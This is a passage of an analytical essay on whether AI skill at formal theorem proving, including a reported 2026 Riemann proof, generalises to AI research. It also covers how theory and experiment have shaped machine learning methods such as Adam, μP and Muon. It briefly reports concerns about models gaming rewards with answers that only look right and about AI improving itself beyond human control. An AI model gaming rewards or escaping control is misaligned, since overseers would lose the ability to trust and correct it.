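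Harmonic is even more cautious about general intelligence. When it announced the $100 million funding round, the company said that it would build mathematical superintelligence into "real-world applications" and that Aristotle would soon help to solve open problems in physics and computer science as well as mathematics. It did not argue that mathematical skill becomes general. The announcement mentions "general intelligence" only in a quotation from Ilya Fushman, the Kleiner Perkins partner who made the investment.

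The large laboratories have at times treated formal proof as a side project. Hong told Madrona that Google began investing in it in 2016, and that OpenAI and Meta later had strong teams, but that each effort lost support. At OpenAI, researchers published several papers and a well-known high school benchmark before the work faded. Some of Meta's people left to found the French company Mistral, and others joined Axiom. At Google DeepMind, she says, the group training the general Gemini model prevailed after AlphaProof's success in 2024. McIlwain guessed that the work came too early and that commercial pressure pushed the laboratories toward products. Hong competes with these companies and hires from them, so her account may be unfair to them, but it fits their choice of general models for the 2025 Olympiad.

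Hilton thinks the main reason laboratories spend so much effort on mathematics is that it has other benefits. Progress in mathematics is relatively easy to achieve, it brings prestige and publicity, and the training methods that researchers discover along the way help them build other abilities. None of these benefits requires a model's mathematical skill to transfer to other tasks.

### Proofs that a computer can check

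One of those lessons is that a model can learn a lot from a reliable automatic score. A model that learns only by imitating people has no examples better than the best human work. But if a program can score the model's attempts, the model can find methods that no person has used and learn from those that succeed.

Szegedy's example was AlphaZero, the game-playing program on which DeepMind modeled AlphaProof. Without studying human games, AlphaZero rediscovered in a few days what players of go, chess and shogi had learned over centuries, and then surpassed them. Lean's kernel could give a system feedback on its proofs, as the rules of go gave AlphaZero feedback on its play. This feedback matters more because there is little human-written Lean code to imitate. Hong estimated in the Turing Post interview that the world had about 10 million tokens of Lean code and more than a trillion tokens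 of the popular programming language Python, roughly 100,000 times as many.

Szegedy also listed ways mathematics is harder than go. A prover has no opponent of equal strength to keep supplying suitably difficult problems. The number of possible next steps is practically unlimited, because a proof may use any known theorem. A failed proof gives little information about which step went wrong, whereas nearly every game of go has a winner. Mathematics is also spread over many loosely connected fields. AlphaProof's translated problems and easier variants partly make up for the missing opponent.

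The results of 2026 make it hard to deny that we can train a model to be better than most people at proving theorems. The claim that such training produces general intelligence also assumes that it is effective for most other kinds of work or that its benefits spread to them. Szegedy seems to have stated a narrower hope by the time he was at the startup Morph Labs. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* describes his plan as creating verifiable data to train models that surpass human scientists "in specialized domains".

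Hilton starts from the same fact about checking but makes nearly the opposite forecast. He thinks it plausible that for several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI will be vastly superhuman at mathematics and still worse than people at most office jobs. He defines "vastly superhuman" as being able to formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, any mathematical statement that a human mathematician could have settled in prose in about 10 years.

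He wrote this after the 2025 Olympiad and expected such a system might take another 4 to 8 years. Besides scale, it would need a way to generate problems that are varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and that increase in difficulty in steps small enough to learn from. It would also need reliable translation from prose into formal language, so that the model can't earn rewards with answers that only look right. He thought both were within reach.

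Progress has been faster than that. No system meets his definition yet, but the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October release are good evidence for the mathematical half of Hilton's forecast.

The other half rests on how hard it is to get feedback. In Hilton's example, a model that is learning to run a small business must wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and even then can't be sure that the decision caused the result. Companies could eventually collect such feedback on a large scale, but Hilton expects it to take years to build what they need for this, whereas what they need for mathematics mostly exists already. He therefore doubts that AI will automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033. He does expect training on tasks where feedback is easy to get to bring some improvement on other tasks. In programming, for instance, he thinks that tasks with automatic tests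 have driven the progress and that other programming tasks have benefited somewhat.

A reader of Hilton's post suggested another way for models to surpass humans, which was to learn to check informal arguments well enough to make Lean unnecessary. That skill might then extend to other work that is fairly easy to check, including some that matters for AI research. Hilton agreed that formal proof probably had little to do with the laboratories' Olympiad results, but he guessed that training still depended on known answers, which people can no longer supply once a model surpasses them. Models have a poor early record as checkers, since most of the answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted on open Erdős problems were wrong. OpenAI's later results suggest that its models check informal arguments far better, but the company has not explained how it trains them.

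Hilton deliberately left out of his forecast the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, so it doesn't address whether mathematical AI could do that. An unnamed commenter objected that this exclusion might be "doing a lot of the work", arguing that a model that was superhuman at everything easy and cheap to check could do much of the programming behind AI research, along with some small experiments. The commenter guessed that fully automating the engineering part of the research would make AI progress about three times as fast, but agreed with Hilton that superhuman mathematics could arrive years before AI could do all of AI research. Hilton replied that AI research "might be a different story".

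Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI (quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Nobody could make a weapon directly from that uranium, but the process that produced it might not stop at 15 percent.

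Yudkowsky is right that much of AI research has a definite test, since a program can compute a trained model's error. Hilton's example of a small business misses this. But Hilton's premise also requires the test to take little time and computation, and in AI research a definite test can take a lot of both. Suppose a training program gives a model 100 attempts at each task, as in the earlier example with sum_even. Lean can check 100 short proofs in minutes. If the task is to find a change that lowers a language model's error, each attempt needs a training run. At one day per run, the 100 attempts would occupy a computing cluster for more than three months and give the model feedback on only one task.

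Researchers can get feedback with less time and compute by shrinking the experiments until a run takes minutes. A model could then practice on thousands of them. But a change that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one. The share of AI research that mathematical training methods could reach therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, and the Riemann proof provides no evidence about that.

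### From the Riemann hypothesis to everything else

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay on X on November 22, 2026, two days after the Riemann proof was announced. His argument is based on the difficulty of the problem rather than on how models train. He claims that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and that AI has now helped to solve it. As quoted by Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he adds that most researchers would call AI research "much less intellectually demanding". He concludes that the models will have all the intelligence they need to take over AI research completely, and that they will be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves".

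Wang's precedent is OpenAI's model o3, which in December 2024 began to solve the hardest problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students. He says these problems already demanded more intellect than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. The models could not yet do that work, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", he says in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. They lacked context, practical know-how and knowledge of particular fields. Over the next two years developers supplied much of this, and the models became strong at programming, cybersecurity and long tasks. He expects the same to happen in nearly every field, this time starting with far more intelligent models.

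Meta has an interest in people believing this. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI. But Wang was praising a competitor's achievement, and Hindustan Times points out that Meta's best model scores below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a widely used index. Wang's essay also warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, which would be an unusual way to promote a product.

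The argument assumes that difficulty forms a single scale, so that a machine able to solve the hardest problems can also solve the easier ones. This is roughly true of students in school, but what machines find difficult has never matched what people find difficult very closely. Ksenia Se, who interviewed Hong for Turing Post, complained that a chatbot had added up meals of 400, 350, 200 and 350 calories and got 800 instead of 1,300. Hong herself thinks that people and AI mathematicians find different things difficult, and that this is why they will still have something to offer each other.

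Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar objection after Elon Musk said the Riemann proof meant superintelligence had arrived. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun notes that no car can yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both replies are fair, but LeCun's example still shows that success at the hardest mathematics does not imply success at everything people find easier. It is less useful against Wang's claim about AI research, because that work is done on computers and needs no sense of the physical world.

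The mismatch between what is hard for humans and what is hard for machines should also make skeptics less confident. According to thezvi, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" about five weeks before the announcement. Claude, asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, gave 0.05 percent. If experts misjudged so badly how hard this problem was for a machine, they may also be wrong about AI research, in either direction.

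Wang's list of remaining gaps weakens his conclusion more than LeCun's reply does. In the passage that Raj quotes, Wang writes that the gaps "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Those gaps cover most of what AI researchers do, although raw intelligence can help at each stage of a project. Choosing which idea to use the team's compute for takes know-how, because a newcomer can list a hundred plausible ideas without knowing which have already failed. Writing and debugging the training code is plumbing. Running the experiments is experimentation, and so is most of the work of finding out why the error fell by 2 percent. Deciding what to try next takes know-how again.

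Wang would answer that developers closed the same gaps in programming and can close them here, and he may well be right. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that coding is now "nearly solved", which few people would have predicted in 2024. But programming was a favorable case, because there was an enormous amount of code to learn from and a program can be run against its tests in seconds. By Wang's account, reaching that point still took about two years after intelligence stopped being the obstacle.

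If intelligence was not what held the models back in December 2024, then the Riemann proof in November 2026, which showed that they are more intelligent, is still weak evidence of when the other gaps will close. Better evidence would be a model that chose a research idea, tested it and drew a conclusion that other people could confirm.

A sufficiently intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments, because they could work out in advance which ones would fail. The inference could still hold if a model could predict the results of most experiments by reasoning alone. Wang's exceptions would then shrink, and mathematical ability would matter a great deal. Wang does not argue for this, and his mention of experimentation suggests that he doesn't assume it.

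Most of the public reaction was to the warning about control rather than to the inference. Lichtenberg reports that the post had more than 8 million views in its first half day, and that Barack Obama's former speechwriter Jon Favreau and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly both called for a response. Wang then clarified that "this path is not inevitable". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants all laboratories to use the vast majority of their compute to serve customers rather than on AI that improves itself. If they did, even a model intelligent enough to do AI research would have little compute for its experiments.

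## Does machine learning advance by proof or by experiment?

Alexandr Wang listed experimentation among the areas where AI models still fall short. Critics of mathematical AI think experimentation is most of AI research. They say machine learning advances when people train models and measure the results, and that theorems about those models come later, if at all. If they are right, an AI that proves theorems would have little to offer AI research.

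### A new normalization layer

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result up. If the numbers grow a little at every layer, they can become enormous by the top of the stack, and training fails. A normalization layer prevents this by rescaling the list. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each number by the root mean square of the list. For the list 2, 4, 4, 8, the squares average 25, so the root mean square is 5 and the output is 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6.

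Suppose a researcher proposes dividing by the largest absolute value instead, which gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 1. This takes less arithmetic, and she hopes a language model with her layer will make fewer errors for the same compute.

She can immediately prove that no output of the layer is larger than 1 and that doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. Lean could check both proofs, but neither result implies that the model will make fewer errors.

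A theorem saying that it will would need assumptions about the data, the network and the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the weights during training. The data are the hardest part. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they admit that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Many theorems assume that the network's error is a convex function of its weights, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads to the bottom. A real network's error is not convex. Theorists also often assume that the optimizer's steps shrink on a fixed schedule that practitioners don't follow.

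Even with all these assumptions, she would probably get only an upper limit on the error. Suppose she proves that the error is at most 6 with her layer and at most 8 with RMSNorm. The true errors could still be 3.1 with her layer and 2.9 with RMSNorm, so her layer could be worse despite its lower limit.

She can answer her question directly with an ablation, in which she trains two models that differ only in the normalization layer and compares them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with existing layers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million weights on ordinary web text. They tried several step sizes for each version, so that none would lose because of a bad setting, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. The target was undemanding,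 equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

Putting RMSNorm before the network's main processing steps instead of after them made training 87 percent more efficient. Using RMSNorm in place of an older layer that also subtracts the average improved efficiency by 9 percent. The team ran its final experiments, including much larger ones than these, in three days on eight graphics processors. Our researcher could add her layer to such a comparison and soon learn how well it performed.

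Her result would hold for one small model on one kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains measured one at a time do not multiply. They reverted four components of a modern transformer, including normalization, to older versions. Multiplying the gains from the separate ablations predicted that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the old one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Normalization also keeps very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit the researcher couldn't measure in a small run. She would therefore have to test her layer in larger models and in other designs, but she knows how to do that. If her theorem made a wrong assumption about text, she would need an experiment to find out.

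### The Adam optimizer and its broken proof

Several machine learning methods worked long before anyone could explain them. The best known is Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014.

To train a network, a program computes each weight's gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight rose slightly. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to its gradient on a small batch of examples. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares, and moves the weight by the step size times m/√v. A weight whose gradients are usually tiny therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually large.

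Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam converges, meaning that its average performance approaches the best possible. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) identified an error in the proof, which assumed that the effective step for a weight never grows. This holds for SGD when the step size shrinks over time, but old gradients gradually fade from Adam's running average, so v can fall and the step can grow.

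"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives a simple problem on which Adam fails. A single weight must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradients repeat in the pattern 3, −1, −1. These add up to 1, so the error is lowest at −1. In units of a small learning rate, SGD moves the weight down 3, then up 1 twice, so each cycle brings it closer to −1. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients, and in this example v gives little weight to old gradients. When the gradient of 3 arrives, v jumps, so Adam divides by about 2.9 and moves the weight down only 1.05 units. Over the next two steps v falls quickly, so Adam divides by about 1.3 and 1.04 and moves the weight up 0.76 and 0.97 units. The weight therefore climbs 0.68 units per cycle and ends at 1, where the error is highest.

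The speed of forgetting depends on a setting called β₂, which is 0.1 in this example. Practitioners usually set it to 0.999, and Adam then works on this problem. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings of the usual kind, there is a problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, whose steps cannot grow. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) pointed out a flaw in the proof for AMSGrad.

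Practitioners kept using Adam. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models on a widely used index. Every developer that disclosed its optimizer used a variant of Adam or of a newer method, Muon, and the Muon users still trained some weights with a version of Adam.

People had been using Adam for more than a decade before *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) gave a proof that fits how they use it. The paper points out that the counterexample fixes Adam's settings first and then picks a problem on which they fail, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then tune the settings. It proves that Adam converges when the settings are chosen after the problem, provided that β₂ is large enough for that problem. It also recommends raising β₂ when training goes badly, especially with small batches.

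A method that converges may still be too slow to be useful, so practitioners also want to know why Adam usually trains language models faster than SGD. Theorists still disagree about the reason. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reviews several partial explanations and notes that SGD can match or beat Adam when batches are small. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (August 2026) still described Adam's practical behavior as "poorly understood".

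### Other methods that came before their theory

Christian Szegedy, who argued that mathematics is the way to general intelligence, also helped to invent one of the critics' favorite examples. In 2015 he and Sergey Ioffe introduced batch normalization, which rescales each number in a layer using its average and spread over a batch of training examples. It made networks much easier to train. They reasoned that as the lower layers learn, their outputs keep shifting, so the upper layers have to keep adjusting. They called this internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalization helped by reducing it.

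*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) argued that the key terms in this account were too vague to tell whether it was true. That year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested it by adding random noise after the batch normalization layers, so that the numbers shifted more than in an ordinary network, and the networks still trained well. They proposed instead that batch normalization helps by making the error surface smoother. Researchers have used normalization of one kind or another throughout this argument, and Simon and colleagues still list it among the inventions they hope simple mathematical models will one day explain.

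Scaling laws came from experiments too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and fitted formulas to their errors. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did the same and got a different answer, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models. Their formula for the error L of a model with N weights that trains on D tokens is

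L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

A larger model shrinks the first term, more text shrinks the second, and 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself. For a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.58.

The two laws lead to very different models. Under Kaplan's law, a laboratory with 100 times as much compute as before should make its model about 29 times as large and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law, it should increase both roughly tenfold. Later experiments corrected Kaplan's result. According to Gundlach and colleagues, researchers traced the disagreement to details of Kaplan's experiments, such as the small size of the models and the way the team counted weights.

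Mathematics helps once somebody has a formula, because finding the best split between weights and text is then a calculus problem. But the numbers in the formula come from data and change with it. Gundlach and colleagues found that using 100 times the compute cuts the avoidable part of the error by about 35 percent, while the results from Hoffmann's team imply about 51 percent. The two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Simon and colleagues list predicting these numbers from first principles as an open problem.

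Classical theory gave correct but nearly useless bounds on how well neural networks generalize, meaning how well they do on examples that were not in the training data. In these bounds, the error on new examples is at most the training error plus a penalty, which grows with the variety of patterns the network could fit. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, so they could evidently fit any pattern. The penalty was therefore so large that the bound on error was 100 percent or more, which rules nothing out. Yet the same networks did well on new pictures when the training labels were correct.

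### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

Some researchers were unhappy with this. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for an influential older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he credited alchemists with discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He did not want a society that depended on such methods for health care and elections.

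Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. The telescope came before optical theory, he wrote, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the theory of flight. He also thought that demanding theory first had already done harm. Neural networks came with no guarantee of convergence, so the field abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that networks worked. He compared this to someone looking for lost car keys under a streetlight despite knowing they dropped them somewhere else.

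LeCun's story about the lost decade is the best argument for experiment, because it shows that preferring proof can do more harm than lacking it. He also doubted that there would ever be many simple theorems specific to neural networks, for the same reason that the Navier–Stokes equations have no general formula for their solutions. OpenAI's proof about those equations doesn't contradict him, because it covers one carefully designed case and doesn't help an engineer predict how air flows over a wing.

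Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less about proofs than the word "alchemy" suggests. A few days after the speech, Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the rigor they wanted was mainly "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, to find out why methods work, and to stop treating a higher benchmark score as an explanation. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later recommended testing new algorithms by deleting one part at a time, a method called ablation.

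The addendum also explains how a theorem about one component can mislead. Practitioners adjust their networks until the usual optimizers can train them, so a new optimizer that is better in theory may do worse on those networks.

### Where the gains came from

Ablations can also show how much each past invention contributed. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this by swapping out the best-known improvements one at a time, including activation functions, position encodings, normalization and Adam. They found a combined gain of less than a factor of 10. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested kept the total below a factor of 100.

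They found most of the missing gain in two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time while keeping a summary of earlier text, to transformers, which can look back directly at earlier tokens. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets gave a factor of 352. The other change, from Kaplan's scaling law to the Chinchilla law, gave a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct.

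The exact figures are uncertain. The experiments used models of up to 29 million weights, and the 2023 budgets are thousands of times larger than any the team used. Changing the gap between the two trend lines by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and another method of calculation gives a far wider range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the extrapolation as heroic. One critic estimates that the 22,000 the team set out to explain may itself be about ten times too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three published rates of progress agree only by accident, since two concern the cost of training models and the third concerns the cost of running them.

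Better text is the other likely source. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later collections contained pages filtered from the whole web, in some cases by a program that learned to predict which pages would improve a model.

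Patel and Han warn that their models were small and that text quality may matter less for large ones. They also think their numbers understate the contribution of model design, because its main benefit was to make enormous training runs possible. With those caveats, their finding counts against the idea that theorems drive AI progress. Deciding which web pages to keep has about as little to do with theorems as any AI research does, and the earlier example of removing duplicate pages is work of the same kind. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make this sort of progress by testing different text.

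These studies don't cover where the ideas came from. An improvement found in an ablation could have started with a theorem, and some optimizers did start with theoretical arguments. But the inventors of the two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' account relied on experiments to justify them. The transformer's designers showed that it translated better than earlier systems, and Hoffmann's team fitted its curves to hundreds of models.

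### What a theory of deep learning would look like

Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning and think its first pieces already exist, though they concede that theory currently "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field. They expect this theory, which they call learning mechanics, to resemble physics more than pure mathematics. It would predict averages, such as the error of a typical network after a given amount of training, and researchers would check the predictions by experiment.

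One part of the program is to study networks simple enough to solve exactly. In a deep linear network, for example, each layer only multiplies and adds, so many layers can't represent anything that one layer couldn't. The weights still interact in complicated ways during training, but the equations for how they change can sometimes be solved exactly. Theorists look in these networks for behavior that also appears in networks used in practice. Another part is to study what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide, much as physicists describe a gas by treating the number of molecules as infinite.

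The paper's reasons for optimism are good. A researcher can write down the exact rule that changes a model's weights and record every weight at every training step, which a biologist studying a brain cannot do. Training is still hard to understand because it is complex and we lack a good description of the data.

A theorem prover could solve the simplified networks, check the calculations and find where an approximation breaks down, but it could not determine whether a simplified network behaves like a real one.

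### Proofs were also scarce

LeCun's examples support theory more than he may have intended. Thermodynamics came after the steam engine but explained how efficient an engine could be, and aerodynamics led to better airplanes. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) mentions that its author, when teaching cryptography, often compares the subject before its modern theory to alchemy. People made ciphers by craft for centuries before mathematics took over much of the subject, and machine learning may still be at that earlier stage.

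All the historical evidence also comes from a time when theorems about machine learning were slow to produce and sometimes wrong. LeCun himself wrote that theorists choose simple phenomena until something complicated becomes important in practice. Choosing is less necessary for a machine that can work on thousands of problems at once. The critics' examples show that proofs mattered little when they took a lot of work, but proofs might be used differently if machines made them easy to produce.

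Adam is a good test case. Lean would have rejected Kingma and Ba's original proof because one of its steps was false. A strong prover might also have found the counterexample, the flaw in AMSGrad's proof and the 2026 theorem within weeks. Practitioners would have gained some useful advice about β₂ years earlier, but they probably would not have trained very different models, because most of them were already using 0.999. Lean would also have accepted the counterexample, which is correct, without any warning that it fixes Adam's settings before choosing the problem, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then choose the settings.

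Being able to produce proofs easily would have helped even less with batch normalization. Nobody could have proved or disproved the original explanation until somebody defined its terms, and then an experiment was enough to test it. The exponents in scaling laws depend on the training text, so proving what they are would first require a mathematical description of that text. Cryptographers had an easier time because they could say exactly what a secure cipher must do without describing the world.

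The scarcity of proofs may matter most for generalization. The classical bounds fail partly because they cover every network that could fit the data, including ones that training would never produce. A much tighter bound that accounts for the training process might exist, and people may have missed it only because it is hard to prove. If an AI found one that correctly predicted which of two designs would generalize better before anyone trained them, the critics would have to revise their view.

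The researcher with the new normalization layer could already do a weaker version of this. She could use a prover to work out which of fifty possible layers train fastest in a simplified network, then run ablations on the best five. That would save her 45 ablations if the same layers are usually fastest in a real network. To check this, she would have to run some of the other 45.

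## Where has mathematics made machine learning better?

A prover could save the researcher with the new normalization layer many ablations if a simplified network predicted what a real one would do. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft and OpenAI, found one such case. They used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how to scale a model's settings as it grows, so that developers can tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. This is probably the best example of theory reducing the number of experiments needed in machine learning. In most other cases, either theory supplied a starting point that researchers refined by trial and error, or an automated search tested many candidates.

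### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines the size of each training step. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high makes the error rise sharply and training fail. Developers find a good rate by trying several, which they can't afford to do with a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. The best rate also changes with the size of the model, so a rate that works for a small model can make training fail for a large one.

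Each unit in a hidden layer sums the outputs of all the units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. The number of units in a layer is its width, n. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. In a network 16 times as wide, the sums would be about 4 times as large, so developers correct for this by starting with weights a quarter of the size.

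The changes that training makes to the weights don't cancel. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, in whichever direction lowers the error, so n changes push the sum the same way, and their total grows in proportion to n. One training step therefore shifts each unit about 16 times as far in the network that is 16 times as wide. To compensate, the learning rate for the hidden weights must be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.001 works best at width 256, the rate at width 4,096 should be 0.001/16, or about 0.00006.

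Only some of the learning rates should be divided by 16, though. The weights that turn a token into the first layer's numbers keep their rate of 0.001, because the sums they are used in don't get longer when the network gets wider. The output weights take the lower rate but must also start 16 times smaller, whereas the hidden weights start 4 times smaller. Yang and Hu had proved in an earlier paper that, within a broad family of such recipes, only this one lets every layer learn as much as possible without the numbers growing without bound as n goes to infinity. They called it maximal update parametrization, or μP.

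Their theorem about the infinite-width limit implies that two sufficiently wide networks will train alike and have the same best learning rate, but it doesn't establish whether a width of 256 is sufficient. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Tensor Programs V* by training transformers of many widths. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual parametrization, but stayed about the same under μP.

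They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The new model beat the published scores of the original at that size and came close to those of one twice as large. All the tuning took 7 percent of the compute used for the large training run. Because the small model is about 170 times smaller, that would be enough compute for roughly a dozen full-length runs of it, or many more short ones, but not for a single trial at full size. The comparison with the original GPT-3 was imperfect because the new model also encoded the positions of words differently, which may explain some of the improvement.

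*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) later tested the method on transformers of up to 10 billion weights and found that it worked in most of the important cases. Yang and colleagues found that settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not carry over reliably, because the best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

Cerebras, a chip company, used μP for a family of open language models in 2023. In April 2025 Meta said it had trained its Llama 4 models with a technique called MetaP, which sets each layer's learning rate and starting weights so that the settings carry over to models of other widths and depths. Meta didn't publish the rule, and most large laboratories don't disclose how they choose learning rates, so nobody outside them knows how much compute μP saves today.

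### Muon

μP says how long each training step should be. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan published in late 2024, changes the direction of the step.

Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and puts out two, and the gradient for its four weights is 5.05 and 4.95 in the first row and 4.95 and 5.05 in the second. Because these values are nearly equal, Adam moves all four weights by about the same amount. This changes the layer's response to an input like (1, 1) but barely changes its response to (1, −1), where the changes nearly cancel. The small differences between the four gradients show that the response to (1, −1) should change too. The gradient has a strength of 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, and Muon gives both a strength of 1. In this example, Muon moves the two weights on the diagonal and leaves the other two alone, so the layer learns about both kinds of input at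 once.

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse derived this step in 2024 by limiting how much one step may change the layer's output, for any input of a given size, and asking which step lowers the error fastest within that limit. In the example, a step with strengths a and b in the two directions lowers the error by about 10a + 0.1b. If neither strength may be more than 1, the error falls most when both are 1. A different limit gives a different optimizer. Limiting how far any single weight may move gives a step close to Adam's. Finding out which limit suits neural networks requires training models.

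Jordan also had to make the step fast to compute. The exact calculation is slow on graphics processors, so Muon uses repeated matrix multiplications that push every strength toward 1. The textbook formula replaces a strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Five rounds of this raise a strength of 0.01 to only 0.076. Jordan searched for coefficients that raise small strengths faster and chose 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵, which takes 0.01 to 0.70 in five rounds. His formula leaves most strengths between about 0.7 and 1.2 instead of bringing them to 1, but in his experiments, models trained just as well with these values as with more accurate ones.

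Other parts of Muon also came from experiments. Muon averages recent gradients, then equalizes the strengths. A 2022 optimizer did these two steps in the opposite order and did not beat well-tuned SGD. Jordan also found that Muon works best on the hidden layers, so its users still train some weights with a version of Adam.

He tested Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error in the shortest time, where it improved the record by a factor of 1.35. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, it cut the time to match the performance of a 2019 OpenAI model from 13.3 hours to 10 on the same hardware. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW, the usual form of Adam, to train its language models. Moonshot first had to add weight decay and adjust the step size for each matrix, two more changes it found by experiment.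 It later used a version of Muon for its large Kimi K2 model.

### Seven multiplications for eight

An optimizer reduces the number of training steps. Developers could also save compute by reducing the arithmetic in each step, most of which is matrix multiplication. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that he had set out to prove this impossible.

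The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions. Each entry of the answer C is the sum of two products, such as C11 = A11·B11 + A12·B21. Strassen's method needs only 7 products:

```
M1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)     C11 = M1 + M4 - M5 + M7
M2 = (A21 + A22) B11            C12 = M3 + M5
M3 = A11 (B12 - B22)            C21 = M2 + M4
M4 = A22 (B21 - B11)            C22 = M1 - M2 + M3 + M6
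M5 = (A11 + A12) B22
M6 = (A21 - A11)(B11 + B12)
M7 = (A12 - A22)(B21 + B22)
```

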